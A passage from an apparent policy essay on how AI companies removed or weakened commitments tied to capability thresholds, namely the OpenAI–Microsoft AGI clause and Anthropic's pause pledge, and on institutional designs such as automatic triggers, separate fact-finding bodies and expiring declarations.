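Neither company published the panel's members, its criteria or a way of choosing them. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* pointed out that the chief executives of both companies had dismissed AGI as a milestone earlier that year. Microsoft's Satya Nadella had called a company's claim to such a milestone "just nonsensical benchmark hacking". He may well have believed this, but his company would also lose money if OpenAI made the claim.

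When OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon in late February 2026, it and Microsoft issued a joint statement saying that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged. This probably reassured investors who already knew the terms, but people who had not seen the definition learned only that it was still in force.

Two months later the companies removed the consequences of a declaration. Under the terms that Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison and the analysis firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) inferred that the clause no longer applied, and GeekWire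 reported in May that the companies had removed it. Brockman confirmed in September that the term no longer triggered anything.

| Stage | What OpenAI gained | What Microsoft gained |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion, and control of whatever it judged to be AGI | A large cloud customer, a licence to earlier technology and a veto over restructuring |
| 2023, as reported | A further $10 billion investment | A test that OpenAI could not meet until its systems could repay early investors in full |
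| October 2025 | Approval to restructure, and freedom to buy computing elsewhere | A 27% stake, rights to models through 2032 and an outside check on any declaration |
| April 2026 | Freedom to sell through any cloud provider, and a cap on its payments | Payments through 2030 that no declaration could stop, and an end to its own payments to OpenAI |

There is no public sign that anyone convened the panel. The provision for it lasted six months, and OpenAI made no declaration for it to verify in that time, so nobody knows how a panel would have ruled with billions of dollars at stake. The two companies never publicly disputed whether a particular model was AGI. They changed who would decide, what would count as AGI and what would follow from a declaration, until the decision no longer affected the contract.

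Removing the clause ended OpenAI's contractual reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft's reason to resist. It also made loose claims about AGI much safer. If Brockman had welcomed journalists to the "AGI era" under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft's lawyers would have wanted to know whether he was making a declaration, and he would have had good reason to define AGI before he spoke.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

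Anthropic also removed a severe consequence as its models became more capable. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed it to pausing training if its models' abilities advanced faster than its protections. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Those protections were ready, so Anthropic could follow the policy without pausing.

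In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan told Time magazine that stopping would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead. The company also thought that test results had been less clear than it had hoped, and that it could not meet the strictest security requirements without help from governments or the rest of the industry. It kept a narrower promise to delay development if it believed both that it led the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

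Chris Painter, METR's policy director, found the change understandable but feared that danger could now grow gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. Other critics replied that Anthropic had known it would have competitors when it made the promise. That matters because a commitment to pause is of little use if it applies only when pausing is easy.

People had already relied on Anthropic's promise to pause when they judged how much regulation the company needed. Anthropic may be right that a pause by one company would do little good, but that is a reason to doubt whether one company should have made the promise. Anthropic's declaration in November that it had met its early warning threshold for automated research did not oblige it to pause. The old policy might not have required a pause either, because it applied only if protections were not ready. But after the change, outsiders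 could no longer point to a rule under which Anthropic would have to stop.

Anthropic could rewrite its policy by itself, whereas OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to change the AGI clause in their contract. In both cases, though, the companies accepted a severe consequence when the threshold seemed distant and removed it when the threshold seemed closer.

### After the Anthropocene vote

The Anthropocene proposal had no comparable money or legal duties attached. The subcommission voted against the epoch, and IUGS confirmed the rejection on 20 March 2024. *Top geology body denies appeal, rejects Anthropocene proposal* (Climate & Capitalism, 2024), which opposed the decision and reprinted the IUGS statement, noted that no further appeal was possible. The Holocene remained the current epoch on the geologists' chart, and Jan Zalasiewicz was resigning as chair of the subcommission.

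People kept using the word "Anthropocene" after the rejection. IUGS expected scientists, politicians, economists and the public to do so, and called the term "an invaluable descriptor" of how people and the environment interact. It also described the working group's data as an essential source for future research. The United Nations Development Programme had already built its 2020 *Human Development Report* around the Anthropocene, although geologists had not approved the term.

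Former members of the working group kept arguing for the Anthropocene outside ICS. Zalasiewicz told Nature that he would seek acceptance for it through other channels. In August 2024 he, Colin Waters, Martin Head and two colleagues argued in Nature that the concept matters even without a formal geological definition. The group also published its rejected proposal, and in 2025 several members answered Damianos's criticisms in print. There is no publicly known new proposal to the subcommission from 2025 or 2026. The ten-year freeze in the commission's guide applies to boundaries that IUGS has ratified, so it would not clearly prevent a new proposal.

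Other supposed effects of the decision are only predictions. The Vienna Anthropocene Network's *Statement on the IUGS Anthropocene Decision* (2024) warned that the decision might encourage climate change deniers and other opponents of science. The network offered no evidence that this had happened, and the effect of one geological vote would be hard to separate from other influences on public opinion about the climate.

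Turner (2024), in *The Anthropocene is Not Formally a Geological Epoch*, instead expected the rejection to be beneficial. He thought the geologists were right because the idea could now unite many disciplines and deserved the widest possible attention. This is also a prediction, and formally recognizing the epoch might have attracted even more attention. Turner also thought the voters had rejected the epoch because the concept was so important outside geology, but the objections IUGS listed were geological.

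Geologists fought bitterly over this decision even though no payments or legal duties depended on it. They cared about the standing of their science and about how the public would interpret a rejection. An AI panel would face similar pressure even if no law or contract mentioned AGI, because the official label would help a company attract investors, customers and staff.

### Automatic triggers

With an automatic trigger, legislators or contracting parties choose the response in advance, and it takes effect as soon as the responsible body makes the finding. They can choose it before they know which company will cross the threshold first. Companies know what to prepare for, and officials can't decide after a finding that the response would be too expensive or would offend an ally.

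The drawback of an automatic response is that anyone who wants to avoid it has to attack the finding or change the rule. A company facing an automatic ban would dispute the test harness, the benchmark and the panel's membership, even if it privately accepted that its model was dangerous. Panel members who thought a ban was excessive would also be tempted to vote against a finding they believed was true.

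Automatic triggers suit measures that impose little burden compared with the harm they might prevent, such as closer monitoring, tighter security and a duty to admit outside testers. OpenAI extended its monitoring of GPT-6 Astra within a day of concluding that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities. A company has much less reason to fight a finding that leads to monitoring than one that forces it to withdraw a product.

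The people who write a trigger can also make it harder to rewrite. The Twenty-seventh Amendment to the US Constitution delays any change in congressional pay until after the next House election, so members can't vote themselves an immediate rise. A law on AI could similarly provide that when a company weakens its safety policy, the change applies only to models whose training begins at least a year later. Under such a law, Anthropic could still have dropped its promise in February 2026, but the promise would have covered every model it started to train before February 2027.

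Such a delay would also preserve bad rules. Anthropic might have learned that a required protection was useless and still have had to apply it for a year. The law could avoid this by letting an outside body approve an earlier change.

Contracts need a different protection, because both parties may want the same change. OpenAI originally adopted the AGI clause to keep its most powerful technology out of an investor's control, for everyone's benefit. The public was not a party to the contract, so it had no say when the companies removed the clause. A threshold meant to protect the public therefore does not belong in a private contract.

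### Separating the finding from the response

Another design gives the factual question to one body and the response to another. In American air safety, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes, and the Federal Aviation Administration decides whether to order them. An investigator can report that a part is dangerous without having to decide whether to ground several hundred aircraft.

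For AI, the expert panel would estimate the probability that a model had crossed a threshold. Officials would decide how bad a false alarm and a miss would be, then choose a response. For example, a 15% chance that a model can help make a biological weapon might justify improving security immediately, but not banning ordinary use. Panel members would have less reason to distort their estimates, because they could report a worrying probability without automatically shutting down a product.

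The separation would not be perfect. If officials banned every model with an estimate above 10%, panel members would soon notice and feel the same pressure as before, particularly when their estimate was close to 10%.

A more serious problem is that officials can ignore a correct finding. In October 1985, scientists in Colombia produced a map showing that mudflows from the volcano Nevado del Ruiz could reach the town of Armero. The scientists had no power to order an evacuation, and officials were reluctant to order an expensive one that might turn out to be unnecessary. The volcano erupted on 13 November, and mudflows killed more than 20,000 people.

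Legislators can make a finding harder to ignore by requiring a prompt answer. When the safety board sends a recommendation to the US Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary must by law reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. An AI regulator would need to answer much sooner, perhaps within two weeks. If it missed the deadline, a short list of precautions could take effect until it replied. The regulator could still reject the panel's advice.

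At the leading AI companies, the same executives approve both the risk assessment and the release. They can consider the evidence and the response together, which saves time. But outsiders can't tell whether an executive rejected a finding because the evidence was weak or because the product was valuable. Even without a regulator, a company could let its safety staff publish the finding and make its executives explain their response separately.

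### Declarations that expire

A provisional declaration takes effect on limited evidence and lapses unless someone renews it. US courts use a similar method in emergencies. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing from the other side, but normally for no more than 14 days, with one extension for good cause. To keep the restriction longer, the party that requested it generally has to present fuller evidence at a hearing where the other side can respond.

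A panel that suspects a model has crossed a danger level but can't yet confirm it could declare a possible crossing for 30 days, require basic precautions and use the time to test the model. OpenAI took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to a firm finding about Astra, so a month can be enough for useful work. To renew the declaration, the panel would have to say what it had learned, and it would need better evidence to impose stricter measures. A company would also have less reason to fight the declaration if it might lose a month of sales than if it might lose the product permanently.

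But an expiry date gives the company a reason to delay access and argue about the tests, so that the declaration lapses before examiners finish. The expiry period should pause whenever the company withholds evidence the panel has requested. A declaration should also cover any successor that is at least as capable, or the company could restart the process by replacing the model with a slightly different one.

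Officials can have the opposite problem and renew a declaration out of habit. Under American law, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and presidents were still renewing it more than 45 years later. An AI panel could guard against this by requiring new tests for each renewal and having some members who did not work on the original declaration review it.

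A provisional finding makes less sense for AGI, but it could still help with a contract. If OpenAI had declared AGI under its October 2025 agreement, the companies could have paid the disputed share of revenue into escrow until the panel decided. Neither company would then have gained by hurrying or delaying the panel.

It is dangerous to let a restriction lapse automatically when the step it prevents is irreversible. If a hold on publishing a model's weights ended because an official missed a deadline, the company could publish them immediately. Restrictions on ordinary sales can reasonably expire by default, but a hold on publishing weights should continue until someone with the authority to lift it decides to.
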